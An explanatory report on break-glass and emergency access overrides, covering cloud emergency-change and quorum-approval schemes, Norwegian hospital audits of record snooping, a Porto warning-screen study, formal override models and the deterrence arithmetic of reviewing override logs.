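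An emergency change is a change that engineers make to a live system before the usual testing and approval, which follow afterward. Whether to skip a staged release depends on how much harm the delay would do and how likely the fix is to go wrong. Suppose a staged release takes two hours and would catch any fault before it did much damage, and the fix has a 5% chance of breaking something else. Releasing the fix everywhere at once saves two hours of outage but carries a 5% risk of causing a new fault everywhere. That is worthwhile only if the new fault would do less than 40 times the harm of one hour's outage. If the engineers are tired and hurried, and the chance of a mistake is 20%, the new fault would have to do less than 10 times that harm.

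One way to allow an emergency change is to let it bypass approval and keep checking it after release. Google Cloud sells a version of its authorization check to customers. If an engineer releases software using breakglass, a feature called continuous validation regularly examines the running software and logs any violation of the customer's policy. These checks run automatically, but someone must still read the log and judge whether the emergency justified the violation.

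Another way is to replace the skipped review with a second person's approval. Barrett and colleagues argue that if every risky action can run with such approval, responders can bypass code review in an emergency without anyone being able to act alone. Approvers can judge a request best when it is for one narrow command with a clear effect. An approver who allows an open session with a powerful tool knows little about what will happen in it.

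Social pressure can also make the second person useless. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer reluctant to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at the engineer's desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team after the fact, or having independent staff audit some or all approvals of a certain kind. They also advise companies to make sure, before building such a system, that people can really refuse.

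A company can also send urgent changes through its normal release process at a higher speed. Google uses the same tools for urgent security updates and for withdrawing faulty releases as it does for routine changes, and varies how fast each one spreads. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting that speed with a separate program, which must give the release tool a token for each server. Because the limiter runs different code, a fault in the release tool probably won't affect it. With this design, responders don't need a rarely used emergency tool, and urgent changes are recorded as completely as routine ones.

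The most common emergency change may be going back to the previous version, which is risky when that version had a security hole. Google describes a scheme that lets operators undo a security fix only for a limited time. Every release has a security number, and each device stores a minimum and rejects any release with a lower number. When engineers fix a serious hole, they give the repaired release a higher number but leave the minimum unchanged, so operators can still return to the old version if the repair causes trouble. Once the repaired release has proved stable, the next release raises the minimum, and the device permanently rejects the version with the hole.

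Google applies a similar limit to emergency stops. After a theft, engineers may need to withdraw credentials across thousands of servers within minutes, but a mistaken or malicious list could withdraw every credential the company has. Each server therefore rejects any list that would withdraw its own credentials, so all the servers ignore a list that names all of them. Nobody has to approve the stop, but a single list can disable at most half the servers, so one person or one stolen account cannot bring down everything.

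AWS warns that staff may gradually start using emergency access for ordinary work because changing a system directly is easier than sending the change through the release process. Barrett and colleagues think team review creates peer pressure against this habit, but they warn that without a culture that takes audits seriously, reviewers start to approve everything automatically and breakglass becomes routine.

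### When the approvers are gone

Some cloud companies now offer quorum approval as a service. AWS (2025) announced Multi-party approval for backups in isolated vaults, which are storage areas kept apart from the customer's working accounts. AWS says that customers locked out of their accounts, by accident or by an attacker, used to go through its support department. They can now ask their own approval team to share the vault with another account. The team's vote is then the emergency path, whereas an emergency override usually bypasses the vote.

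According to AWS, an approval team has between three and 20 approvers and must require at least two approvals. Every approver must accept an invitation within 24 hours, and the team becomes inactive if one of them declines. Once the team is active, it must approve any change to its own members or threshold, so an administrator cannot get a request approved by replacing the approvers with allies.

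The same protection can lock out an honest customer, because if too many approvers leave, those who remain cannot approve replacements. If each approver has a 20% chance of dropping out unnoticed within a year, a team of three with a threshold of two has a 10.4% chance of having fewer than two approvers left after a year. With five approvers and the same threshold, the chance is 0.7%. However, adding approvers gives thieves more targets. If each credential has a 2% chance of being stolen, as in the earlier example, the chance that a thief gets two rises from 0.12% to 0.38%.

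To recover the team, AWS's *Troubleshooting* tells the customer to open a support ticket with the names of the team and of a failed approval session, a statement of the business impact and a new list of approvers. AWS reviews the case and, if it agrees, explains how to recover the team. The customer must already have tried and failed to get approval, and the instructions give no response time or criteria for accepting a case. A customer that has deleted the sign-in service behind its team must first build a new one and appoint approvers who were not in the old team, then open the same kind of ticket.

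AWS staff therefore make the final decision to override the customer's quorum. Unlike Microsoft's emergency account, this approach does not create a powerful credential that one of the customer's employees could misuse. But the customer depends on AWS to respond quickly and to distinguish genuine requests from fraudulent ones, which is hard when the people who could confirm a request have left.

AWS has since added features that make the support ticket less likely to be needed. AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval* defines a team as potentially unhealthy if an approver's sign-in no longer works or if the approver hasn't responded to a request for 90 days, and administrators get a monthly report. An approver may not have responded only because there were no requests, though. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests, which administrators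 can send to see who answers. If some approvers have changed jobs, a test can reveal this while enough others remain to vote in replacements.

A quorum also fails if one person can cast several votes. The administrators who manage sign-in could reset an approver's password and vote in that person's name. AWS (2026) addressed this by emailing each approver a six-digit code, valid for ten minutes and three attempts, which gives random guessing a three-in-a-million chance of success. This presumably works only if the same administrators don't also control the approvers' mailboxes, which they may well do in a small company.

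### A smaller quorum for emergency lending

When approvers are missing, the Federal Reserve's rules let fewer members decide rather than sending the decision to an outsider. Two members are enough for emergency lending, instead of the usual four.

With five members in office, each reachable 70% of the time independently of the others, the Board would lack its ordinary quorum 47% of the time. Fewer than two members would be reachable only 3.1% of the time. Real members are surely easier to reach than that, but the gap shows how much it helps to require only two members when several are unreachable in an emergency.

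The rule's conditions limit its use. The vote must be unanimous, so each member who takes part has a veto. Members must also try to contact the others, which prevents two like-minded members from acting when the rest are merely inconvenient to call. A later reviewer could check those attempts if somebody kept a record of the calls. In an approval system run by software, a threshold that falls when people cannot be reached has the same weakness as any override that starts automatically. An attacker who holds two credentials can try to cut off the other approvers instead of obtaining a third credential.

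A company that copied the Fed's rule for payments would need to decide how long to wait for a reply before treating an approver as unreachable. If each approver independently has a 70% chance of answering within an hour and a 95% chance within a day, a 3-of-5 quorum fails 16.3% of the time after one hour but only about 0.1% of the time after a day. A reduced quorum therefore helps most with payments that cannot wait until the next day.

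### Who may act, and who checks

The cloud procedures are more specific about alerts and drills than the hospital rules, but just as vague about how soon a person must review what happened. Microsoft calls for a review after every use but sets no deadline, and the only interval in the Google chapters is a weekly team meeting, given as an example.

| Arrangement | Who may act | Time limit | Record | Reviewer | Deadline for review |
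|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: audited override | Roles that the organization names | Only under the conditions it names | Audit records | Not named in the control | None in the control |
| NIST: short-term emergency account | Staff who receive it in the crisis | Fixed period, then automatic removal or disabling | Log of the account's creation, changes and removal | Not named in the control | None in the control |
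| Microsoft: emergency account | People on an authorized list | None | Sign-in and activity logs, with an alert at each sign-in | A review team prepared in advance | After every use, with no set date |
| AWS: emergency account | Authorized administrators, with a colleague's or manager's approval | Until normal sign-in works again | Successful and failed requests, and activity in the account | Security team, for alerts outside declared emergencies | None |
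| Barrett and colleagues: breakglass at Google | Usually the engineers who keep the service running | None stated | Single actions where possible, otherwise the opening of a session | The user's own team | Weekly, as an example |
| AWS: recovery of an approval team | AWS, at the customer's request | None stated | Support ticket and statement of business impact | AWS | Before the recovery |

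## What hospital logs, audits and trials show

Staff at some Norwegian hospitals have used an override for about one record view in six, although hospital rules treat overrides as exceptions. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on overrides. They found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They also judged that it was not feasible to check the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons came from a ready-made list or explained nothing.

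### How often staff override

According to Hystad, Røstad later counted overrides at eight hospitals in central Norway that used the same record system. In one month, staff used self-activated access, which DIPS calls green-light access, 54,096 times (17% of all record views) and the emergency right 67 times.

Hystad puts those 67 uses at 0.07% of record views, but the other figures imply about 0.02%. If 54,096 views were 17% of the total, the total was about 318,000. The 0.07% is either an error or based on a different total, which would be about 96,000. Either way, staff chose the lighter override about 800 times for every use of the emergency right.

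Norway's follow-up rule covers only the emergency right, so each of the eight hospitals had to follow up an average of about eight overrides a month and could leave about 6,800 unchecked. At five minutes each, checking all 54,096 would have taken about 4,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for 30 people.

A hospital surely sees more than eight emergencies a month, so the 67 uses don't measure how often emergencies happen. Ordinary and self-activated access probably cover most of them. Staff also have a reason to choose the lighter override, because it requires less typing and no follow-up.

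A project at Rikshospitalet, the national hospital in Oslo, found a similar share. According to Hystad, self-activated access accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened to read or write. In the project's interviews with 17 clinicians who used self-activated access a lot, about half found it irritating, and the other half said that people get used to it.

In a master's thesis on access control at Norwegian hospitals, Magnussen and Stavik describe staff using emergency access extensively in everyday work. They probably count self-activated access as well, since the eight hospitals recorded so few uses of the emergency right. Their simulation suggests that a large hospital could not check every log entry in which staff had widened their own access, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

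Staff may override access controls often because they are curious, or because their ordinary access is too narrow for their work. Andresen's doctoral thesis on access to health information, *Tilgang til og videreformidling av helseopplysninger* (2011), offers some evidence for the second explanation. In autumn 2007, Andresen sent a questionnaire to 300 doctors, 200 medical secretaries and 200 radiographers in Norway, and 57% replied. Of those, 26.5% had met access limits strict enough to hinder their work, half of them within the previous two months.

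Other clinicians could see too much. Hystad cites a 2011 survey by Økland and colleagues of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, in which about 52% agreed, fully or partly, that they could open information on patients for whom they had no clinical or administrative responsibility. The same hospital can give staff both too much access and too little, because access tied to a ward includes patients whom colleagues look after and leaves out those about to arrive.

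In the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad concluded from logs, interviews, workshops and observation that access should follow the process of care. Røstad and Edsberg had already suggested using the more informative reasons in the log to list needs that the ordinary rules should cover. Magnussen and Stavik expected that tying access to treatment decisions would probably reduce overrides and save clinicians considerable time.

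After the Sørlandet trust made this change, Hystad questioned a panel of staff and system administrators in several rounds and drew reports from the trust's record database. The change may have reduced the number of overrides, but clinicians still needed them extensively to keep patients safe, perhaps partly because the record system could not fit access to the work of every staff group. The overrides still produced long logs that nobody followed up systematically.

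### What the stated reasons are worth

A reviewer judging an override from the log depends on the reason the user gave. At Rikshospitalet, about a third of the most frequent users of self-activated access did not consciously choose a reason from the list. They may still have had a good reason to open the file, but the log doesn't show what it was.

Typed reasons are not much more informative. Andresen reports that staff who use the emergency right often fill the free-text box with a stock phrase such as "health care", which would be true of almost any legitimate opening of a record.

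Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) examined the same problem in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 audit of four hospital trusts. The record systems accepted any word or character as a reason, even a full stop. The ready-made reasons also fitted the staff's actual work poorly. The auditors concluded that the trusts had too little evidence to check whether the override had really been needed.

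If 1% of overrides are improper, and a third of honest users and half of snoopers give a careless reason, then a careless reason raises the chance that an override is improper only from 1% to 1.5%. A snooper who gives a plausible false reason is even harder to detect. To check the reason, the reviewer needs other facts, such as whether the patient had an appointment that day or whether the user was on duty.

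Hospitals could reject empty or one-character reasons, which would remove the most useless entries, but hurried clinicians would probably type "health care" instead. Asking for a referral or appointment number, like the ticket numbers that Barrett and colleagues prefer, would help reviewers more. But it would also take longer in the cases that matter most, and a real emergency may have no referral yet.

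### Four hospital trusts under audit

The audit covered Oslo University Hospital, Helse Bergen, St. Olavs Hospital and the University Hospital of North Norway. All four had written procedures that called for routine log checks, both on the trust's own initiative and when patients asked, but none made systematic checks on its own initiative. The few checks mostly followed a patient's request, and Riksrevisjonen judged that it was almost a matter of chance whether a trust would discover snooping. A patient must suspect something before asking, and most people have no way of knowing that a neighbor who works at the hospital has read their file.

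At the University Hospital of North Norway, the procedure gave the job of ordering a check to the person responsible for the patient's record. The trust did not name that person in the record, so in practice nobody in particular had the job. Clinic and department managers were formally responsible for who got access, but they thought a higher level was handling the upkeep. The higher level neither checked access systematically nor made sure the departments did.

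Some findings show that override counts can be unreliable. In two trusts, staff had borrowed each other's user names and passwords, so a log entry could name someone who had not opened the file. In North Norway, one person's self-activated access also opened the record to other staff for 24 hours, across general medicine, psychiatry and addiction treatment. Those colleagues could read it through their normal access, so a single logged override could cover many readers.

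In the trusts that used DIPS, staff could see all of a patient's admissions, outpatient visits and referrals, including those in psychiatry, without an override and without opening the record itself. A referral could show a diagnosis. In Oslo and North Norway, normal access to the records of psychiatric and addiction patients also did not expire when treatment ended. A snooper who wanted only to know whether a neighbor had been a psychiatric patient might therefore leave no trace in the override log.

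The health ministry told the auditors that wide access requires good logging and a working system of control, but they found wide access without such a system. Riksrevisjonen considered this more worrying because parliament had voted in June 2014 to let staff open records held by other organizations, a change that would need far better checks than the four trusts had.

Andresen had earlier warned against reading too much into inspections of this kind, because inspectors look for weaknesses and a hospital whose main job is treating patients will usually have some in its information security. The warning applies to judgments of degree, such as how broad a trust's normal access was. An internal audit in August 2013 had concluded that the trusts in central Norway controlled access well, but a year later Riksrevisjonen criticized St. Olavs, in the same region, for very broad access. The finding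 on log checks is more reliable, because all four trusts had promised the checks in writing and none carried them out systematically. But four large trusts may not represent every Norwegian hospital, and the audit did not measure how much snooping the missing checks would have found.

The health minister accepted the recommendations and said the regional health authorities would have to report on their progress. In November 2025, the Sørlandet trust (SSHF) approved *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* (2025), an instruction on logging and log checks. It adapts a regional document and is due for revision within two years. The four trusts in the 2014 audit had such documents too, so whether the instruction works will depend on how many checks Sørlandet's staff make.

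### Searching the log by machine

Staff at Rikshospitalet opened records more than a million times in October 2010. Reviewing each entry for ten seconds would take about 2,800 hours. Hospitals therefore often checked only the override logs, but at the shares of overrides found in Norway, that would still leave about 150,000 entries to review for the month. It would also miss anyone who snooped through ordinary access.

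Software can rank log entries by how unusual they look, so that people read only the top-ranked ones. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012. The project team wrote 17 scenarios of unusual behavior that might point to snooping and tested eight of them. The program scored each opening of a record by how far it departed from normal use. Of about 7.3 million openings, 150 scored especially high, and the heads of the clinics followed up on 29 of them.

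The pilot reduced the review work to about one entry in 49,000. Roughly one in five of the high-scoring entries seemed worth pursuing, but a manager's decision to pursue a case does not establish misuse. If one opening in 1,000 were improper, there would have been 7,300 improper openings, and a random sample of 150 entries would include 0.15 of them on average. If all 29 pursued cases were also misuse, the program would have found nearly 200 times as many improper openings as random picking, but it would still have missed more than 99% of them.

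The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but surveys suggest snooping was common. In Andresen's questionnaire, 17.6% of respondents admitted having read patient information without a good professional or ethical reason at least once, and 3.5% had done so within the previous two weeks. The later survey at Oslo University Hospital found that 13.6% had done it. In a hospital with 5,000 users, 3.5% would mean 175 people in any two weeks. People may hide such behavior even in an anonymous survey, so the true figures could be higher. Hystad also mentions a Swedish study in which 40 of 41 interviewees said colleagues read records improperly, but that does not give a rate, since many may have had the same few colleagues in mind.

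Only five of Andresen's respondents had been asked why they had read a patient's information, four by a security, IT or privacy officer and one by a manager. About 70 had admitted to snooping. Even if all five were among those 70, more than nine in ten of the people who admitted to snooping had never been questioned about it.

The pilot's final report concluded that spot checks were not enough to control snooping in a hospital of that size. In June 2013, the steering group of Norway's national body for health IT decided to develop a national method for analyzing logs statistically. When Riksrevisjonen published its audit in 2014, Oslo University Hospital was still among the trusts without systematic checks, and the auditors recommended developing tools that could detect snooping.

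A supplier told Hystad that a hospital using such a program must agree on the patterns, supply data on patients and employees as well as the log, and keep the system up to date as work changes. Someone must also read the flagged cases. At the pilot's rate, one clinic head might see only a handful, but lowering the threshold to catch more snoopers would soon send managers thousands of entries to explain.

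### A warning screen in Porto, before and after

Records at Hospital S. João in Porto allow a comparison of the same records with and without an override. Portugal passed a law protecting genetic information in January 2005, and the hospital put it into practice more than four years later. The hospital's ethics commission authorized 11 doctors to read reports containing genetic information. Other doctors had to break the glass to read these reports, and their superiors received a weekly email listing the attempts.

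*A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* compares 15 weeks when the system showed the warning, from May 13 to August 26, 2009, with the same weeks in 2008, when it did not. Of the 471 attempts to open a genetic report in the 2009 period, 385 were by doctors outside the authorized group. These doctors went ahead in 208 cases and turned back in 177, usually by answering no and sometimes by closing the browser.

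The study's main result is that accesses by unauthorized doctors fell from 17% to 11% of the genetic reports available. But the number of reports had tripled, from 1,093 to 3,274. The 11% for 2009 roughly matches all 385 attempts, including those in which the doctor turned back. Doctors opened the report in 208 of those attempts, or 6.4% of the reports available. The share therefore fell further than the study reported, while the number of unauthorized openings rose slightly, from about 186 (17% of 1,093) to 208.

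The better measure depends on what makes a doctor open a report. The share is the right measure if every report is equally likely to be opened, because three times as many reports should then bring three times as many openings. But clinicians mostly need recent results. In 2008 the oldest labeled report was nine months old, whereas by August 2009 many were over a year old and probably of little interest. If doctors open reports mainly when they are new, the number added during each 15-week period matters more. Assuming that reports arrived steadily, the hospital added about 420 in the 2008 period and 630 in the 2009 period.

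| Unauthorized openings | 2008, no warning | 2009, with warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | about 186 | 208 | +12% |
| Per 100 reports in the system | 17 | 6.4 | −63% |
| Per 100 reports added in the period (estimate) | 44 | 33 | −25% |
| Per unauthorized doctor who tried to open one | 2.6 | 1.6 | −38% |

The last row adjusts for a rise in the number of unauthorized doctors who clicked on a genetic report, from 72 to 130, perhaps because more doctors were using the system. With the warning, these doctors opened fewer reports each, on average. The warning probably reduced unauthorized reading, but the reduction could be anything from modest to large.

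A control group would have narrowed that range by separating the effect of the warning from other changes at the hospital over the year. The hospital could have shown the warning on a random half of the genetic reports and left the other half open. Growth in the number of users or loss of interest in old reports would then have affected both halves, so the difference between them would have been due to the warning.

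The warning deterred fewer than 177 people, although 177 attempts ended in turning back. Of the 130 unauthorized doctors, 83 went ahead at least once and 98 turned back at least once. If the two tables count the same people, 51 doctors did both and only 47 never went ahead. According to the study, some users also mistook the warning for a program fault at first and tried several times in a row, so some of the 177 attempts may be first clicks on reports that the same doctor opened soon afterwards.

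A doctor who turned back may still have needed the report. Only five of the 11 authorized doctors opened any genetic report in the 15 weeks, and users outside that group made 82% of the attempts. Urgency was the most common reason users gave for going ahead, but the study found it too vague to be of much use. Another of the most common reasons was that the user ought to belong to the authorized group, which could be an excuse or a sign that the ethics commission's list was too short. About a third of those who went ahead wrote a reason of their own.

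The weekly emails covered about 26 unauthorized attempts across the whole hospital, few enough for managers to read. This makes warnings on one narrow class of documents easier to review than Norway's general overrides, which numbered thousands a month in each hospital. However, the study left for later research whether managers asked anyone for a justification. Only doctors used the system at the time, so the results may not hold for nurses or administrative staff.

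Several members of the same team later returned to the logs of the override on genetic reports. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, used them to find problems with the screen as well as with security. They argued that logs quickly show where users have trouble with a feature, without disturbing them, and that designers can then choose better methods for studying the cause.

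### Records left unread

Logging is meant to deter people from reading records unnecessarily, but it can also keep them from reading records they need. In Andresen's survey, 15.6% of respondents had at some time avoided reading patient information because they feared or disliked the idea that their access might be logged. Of these, 76.7% had skipped information they had no concrete need for. But 5.1% of all respondents had skipped something they themselves thought they should have read.

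The survey at Oslo University Hospital found more avoidance, with 14.7% agreeing, fully or partly, that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading information they professionally ought to have read. The two figures don't show a rise, because the surveys covered different groups of staff and asked different questions. The Oslo survey asked how far people agreed with a statement, while the other asked whether it had ever happened.

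By Andresen's figures, about 120 of every 1,000 people had held back from an unnecessary reading of a record and 51 from a necessary one. If each had done so once, logging would do more harm than good when a missed necessary reading was more than about 2.3 times as harmful as an unnecessary one. On that assumption, a hospital that accepts wide access because it considers a wrongful refusal fifty times as harmful as an unnecessary reading would have to conclude that its log did more harm than good.

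That conclusion is probably too strong. The survey counted only people who remembered being put off, while others may never have thought of looking because they knew the system kept a log. Investigators also need the log after misuse. And doctors who skip something they should have read may learn the same facts from a colleague or the patient. Neither survey covered what happened to the patients, so these figures don't show how often avoidance led to worse treatment.

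Some of the avoidance comes from the access system as a whole, not from the log. Hystad cites a survey by Faxvaag and colleagues in which 37% of the hospital staff who answered had put off work, and 25% had not looked at a patient's record before providing care. The survey didn't establish why, but staff complained that logging in took too long. Each warning screen or demand for a reason adds to that delay, which could prevent more necessary record checks than fear of the log does.

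The fear Andresen found was out of proportion to how often staff were questioned. More than one in seven respondents had held back because of the log, but about one in 80 had ever been questioned about what they had read. Hospitals could reassure cautious staff by publishing how rarely this happens, but that would also reassure staff who want to read records out of curiosity. They could instead tell staff which uses they will always accept, such as a doctor reading the history of a patient they are about to see, and promise that a question about an override is not an accusation.

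## Models of overriding and review

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that designers of security systems try to limit the harm of letting people in but rarely weigh the harm of keeping them out. The paper describes an "optimistic" alternative in which each access is presumed legitimate, so nobody has to certify an emergency before acting. If an access turns out to be illegitimate, staff find it in an audit and restore the system to its earlier state.

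Optimistic security depends heavily on being able to undo the damage. Suppose an improper change to a file does D = 50 units of harm and refusing a genuine request does R = 10. By the hospital threshold, p > D/(R + D), the system should grant only requests that are more than 83% likely to be genuine. If staff can restore the file from a copy, reducing the harm to 1, the threshold drops to 9%. Disclosure can't be undone, so the approach suits changing data better than reading it.

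### A third answer besides yes and no

Rissanen, Firozabadi and Sergot's *Towards a Mechanism for Discretionary Overriding of Access Control* (2004) describes a system that can refuse a request but marks some refusals as ones the user may override. Whoever writes the policy decides beforehand which refusals these are, and the user certifies the emergency. If the user overrides a refusal, the system allows the access and some authority audits it.

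*How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) builds break-glass overrides into role-based access control (RBAC), in which permissions belong to roles, such as nurse or specialist, and people get them by holding the role. Standard RBAC can only grant or deny a request. The paper's model, BTG-RBAC, adds a third response, indicating to the application that this user may break the glass.

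Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the rules. In the simple version, let P be the set of permissions that roles always have, and Q the set they have only once the glass is broken. Let B be a stored value that is 1 if the glass is broken and 0 if it isn't. For a role r that requests a permission p, the answer is:

- grant, if (r, p) ∈ P, or if (r, p) ∈ Q and B = 1
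- break glass, if (r, p) ∈ Q and B = 0
- deny, otherwise

The system grants access to people whose role normally allows it. People whose role allows it only in an emergency get access if someone has already declared one. If nobody has, the system offers them the chance to declare one. It refuses everyone else.

The full version attaches duties to breaking the glass. In one of Ferreira's examples, the system must notify a manager, write to the audit log and set B back to 0 after 30 minutes. When a user accepts the warning, the application requests permission to break the glass, receives the list of duties, carries them out and repeats the original request, which now succeeds. The rule engine doesn't perform these duties, so a badly written application could open the record without telling the manager.

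The override must also be reset, or one emergency would leave the record open permanently. The engine can reset it after a fixed time or number of accesses, another program can do so, or the policy can assign the task to a named role.

Ferreira's model also lets the policy's author choose how widely an override applies. B can apply to a single role, action, object or period, or to wider combinations. Ferreira compares the widest settings to a hotel fire door, where one guest breaks the glass and everyone can leave. B cannot be limited to an individual user, however, so if 40 nurses share a role and one of them breaks the glass, the other 39 can read the same record until the reset without seeing a warning.

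Ferreira and Lenzini, in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation in Role-based Access Control for Healthcare*, criticized this feature as inviting abuse, because the colleagues in the example policy have no duties. The policy could require a log entry for each later reading, as Ferreira's example does for another role, but the colleagues still would not have to accept responsibility or give a reason. The 24-hour opening that Norwegian auditors found at a hospital trust had the same weakness.

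Ferreira and Lenzini's own rule has no stored B. Let π be the set of permissions that each user holds, and a the user's answer to the warning. User u may use permission p if

(u, p) ∈ π, or a = yes and (u, BTG(p)) ∈ π,

where BTG(p) is the permission to break the glass on p. Each user must therefore break the glass personally. The cost is more warnings, since a doctor who needs ten protected documents may have to answer ten times, unless the system treats them as one request.

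They also combine the override with delegation, in which one user passes a permission to another. In their example, a patient gets a worrying HIV test result while her doctor is away and can't be reached. If the substitute doctor had a permanent right to break the glass, he could misuse it at any time. Instead, the absent doctor gives his assistant the right to break the glass to transfer reading rights to the substitute. The assistant can declare the emergency but cannot read the test, and the substitute can read it only after the assistant acts. This is a form of dual control because a second person certifies the emergency, and it fails if the assistant is also unreachable.

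Adding a break-glass option to an existing system takes modest work. Ferreira's prototype protected student records in a scenario based on the University of Nottingham. Its existing decision software could only grant or deny access and had no memory, so the team added a layer around it that checked whether a person was allowed to read a record and, if not, whether they were allowed to break the glass. Professors could read confidential records directly, lecturers could break the glass, and students were refused. The work took three months.

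### Encryption that can be broken once

All these rules work only if every request goes through them. Someone who controls the storage can read the files directly unless they are encrypted, but encryption also locks out a user who loses the key. *Attribute-based Encryption with Break-glass* (Brucker, Petritsch and Weber) adds an override to a kind of encryption in which a person's attributes determine whether they can decrypt. *Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) addresses the case in which a user stores encrypted files with a cloud company and then loses the key or dies, and someone needs to recover the files without knowing any secret.

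Giving the key to a friend, or splitting it among a group as in Shamir's scheme, would protect against its loss but not its abuse. If the group secretly agreed to decrypt the files, Scafuro writes, "there is no way for the user to ever notice." Scafuro's design lets the cloud company break the encryption on each file exactly once, and the company cannot hide that it has done so.

Anyone can ask the company to break a file. The company sends an alert to an address the owner registered beforehand and waits for a fixed time. An owner who still has the secrets for that address can refuse. If the owner doesn't refuse, the company treats the request as permitted, assuming that an owner who didn't ask for the file would probably still have the secrets and object.

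Both sides need proof that no one refused after the alert. Scafuro suggests posting the alert on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls. The entries that follow then prove that no refusal came, but the public can also see that one of the company's customers has lost a key. An email provider could instead confirm that no refusal came, but both sides would have to trust it.

Silence is weak evidence of an emergency, because an owner who is ill or traveling is also silent. An impostor who asks during that silence would receive the file with a valid proof of permission. If an owner checks the alert address at random moments, on average every five days, the owner would not see the alert in time in about 6% of cases with a 14-day wait and about 0.25% with a 30-day wait. Both waits are too long for a doctor treating an unconscious patient.

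The decryption happens in a tamper-proof token that contains the owner's key, which the owner prepares and sends to the company. The token accepts a file only with the company's signature. It returns the contents encrypted with a new key chosen by the requester, so the company learns nothing in a legitimate request. It also produces a new encrypted copy to replace the old one, marked as broken and including the company's signature.

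The token doesn't check whether the permission is real, so a dishonest company can read a file without it. But the owner will find the mark at the next download and can use the signature to prove the violation to others. The company might try to hide this by returning an old, unmarked copy. Every file therefore carries the time of its last update, and the company must have the token renew each one at regular intervals, which makes an out-of-date copy a sign of cheating.

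Scafuro calls the construction impractical and offers it as proof that such a scheme is possible. A customer with a million blocks of data, renewed daily, would need the token to process about 12 blocks a second, even if no emergency ever came. The scheme also relies on deterrence. An unknown server operator could read everything once and disappear, so Scafuro limits the scheme to companies with a reputation to lose.

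### Letting sensors declare the emergency

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* uses software, rather than the judgment of the user or the owner, to determine whether there is an emergency. A health professional attaches medical sensors to the patient and identifies the patient biometrically. The software compares readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen with fixed criteria for emergencies such as cardiac arrest, stroke and severe allergic reaction. A fixed table lists which categories of past treatment are relevant to each emergency.

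The software sends its conclusion to an outside authority, which issues a signed token for one professional, one patient, specific categories of treatment episodes and a limited time. The record system releases only episodes in those categories. Patients' earlier refusals of consent don't affect what it releases.

In simulations with 500 made-up records, the share the system released ranged from 7% for low blood sugar to 22% for physical trauma. With 1,000 records, the range was 4.5% to 14.6%. These figures measure how much the system withheld, but not whether a doctor would have needed any of it. The simulation labeled the records with the categories in the relevance table, so it couldn't test whether gaps in the table or careless labeling would cause the system to withhold an important record.

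The outside authority receives only the software's conclusion and a digital fingerprint of the readings. The fingerprint lets a later reviewer check that nobody altered the stored readings, but the authority can't tell from it whether the patient is in cardiac arrest, so it has to trust the sensors and the software.

Some emergencies don't show up in vital signs. The framework would release nothing for a confused patient with a normal heart rate, even if the patient had a dangerous allergy to a drug they were about to receive. The framework also fails if the authority can't be reached. Because the software enforces the limits without encryption, anyone who gains control of the record system can read everything.

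### When misuse does not pay

These models rely largely on review after the override, except where a second person or an outside authority must act first. Ferreira expects users to cut back to accesses they can justify once they know that someone audits them and will act on the results.

Let r be the chance that someone reviews a particular override, d the chance that the reviewer recognizes misuse, F the penalty and b the gain from misuse. A person who misuses the override gains b for certain and loses F with probability r × d. Misuse doesn't pay when

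r × d × F > b.

In the Norwegian monthly counts, staff used self-activated access 54,096 times. At five minutes per check, one full-time reviewer can check about 1,800 of these uses, so the review rate r is 3.3%. If the reviewer recognizes half of the misuse, d is 0.5 and the chance of being caught is about 1.7%. The penalty must then be about 60 times the gain to deter misuse. Staff used the emergency right only 67 times, and a reviewer could check all of those uses in a day. With r at 100% and d still 0.5, the penalty must be only more than twice the gain.

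If satisfying curiosity about a neighbor is worth a day's pay, a penalty of just over two days' pay is enough to deter misuse in the second case. The first case requires a penalty of about 60 working days' pay, which few hospitals would impose for reading one file. Adding a second reviewer would halve that penalty to 30 days' pay. Raising d to 100% would have the same effect, but no reviewer recognizes every misuse.

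Repetition doesn't make misuse easier to deter. Someone who misuses self-activated access ten times has a 15% chance of being caught at least once. If the penalty is the same for ten misuses as for one and comes only after all ten, it has to be 65 times the gain from a single misuse to deter the misuse.

A snooper's decision depends on what he or she believes r to be. Norwegian hospitals rarely questioned anyone about a record, so many staff probably believed r was close to zero. A hospital that raises its review rate without telling anyone will catch more misuse but deter little of it.

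### Choosing what to review

Where staff can choose between two overrides, as in Norway, those who want to snoop will use the one that nobody reviews. Researchers call this kind of contest an audit game. A reviewer with limited time decides how often to check each type of access, and staff who know these rates decide whether to misuse their access and which type to misuse.

Suppose 2,000 of 54,000 monthly overrides involve the most tempting records, such as those of colleagues, neighbors and celebrities, and that a user gains ten times as much from misusing one of these as from misusing any other. The reviewer can still check 1,800 overrides, and d is still 0.5.

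| Review plan | Tempting records checked | Penalty needed | Other records checked | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all | 3.3% | 600b | 3.3% | 60b |
| Tempting records only | 90% | 22b | 0% | No penalty is enough |
| Rates in proportion to the gain | 25% | 80b | 2.5% | 80b |

Here b is the gain from misusing an ordinary record. If the hospital can impose a penalty of 80b or slightly more, the third plan deters misuse of both kinds. If the most it can impose is 50b, the third plan deters nobody. In that case, the hospital should check just over 40% of the tempting records, enough to deter their misuse, and use the remaining time to catch some of the misuse of the other records. The best way to divide a reviewer's time therefore depends on the penalty, which another department may control.

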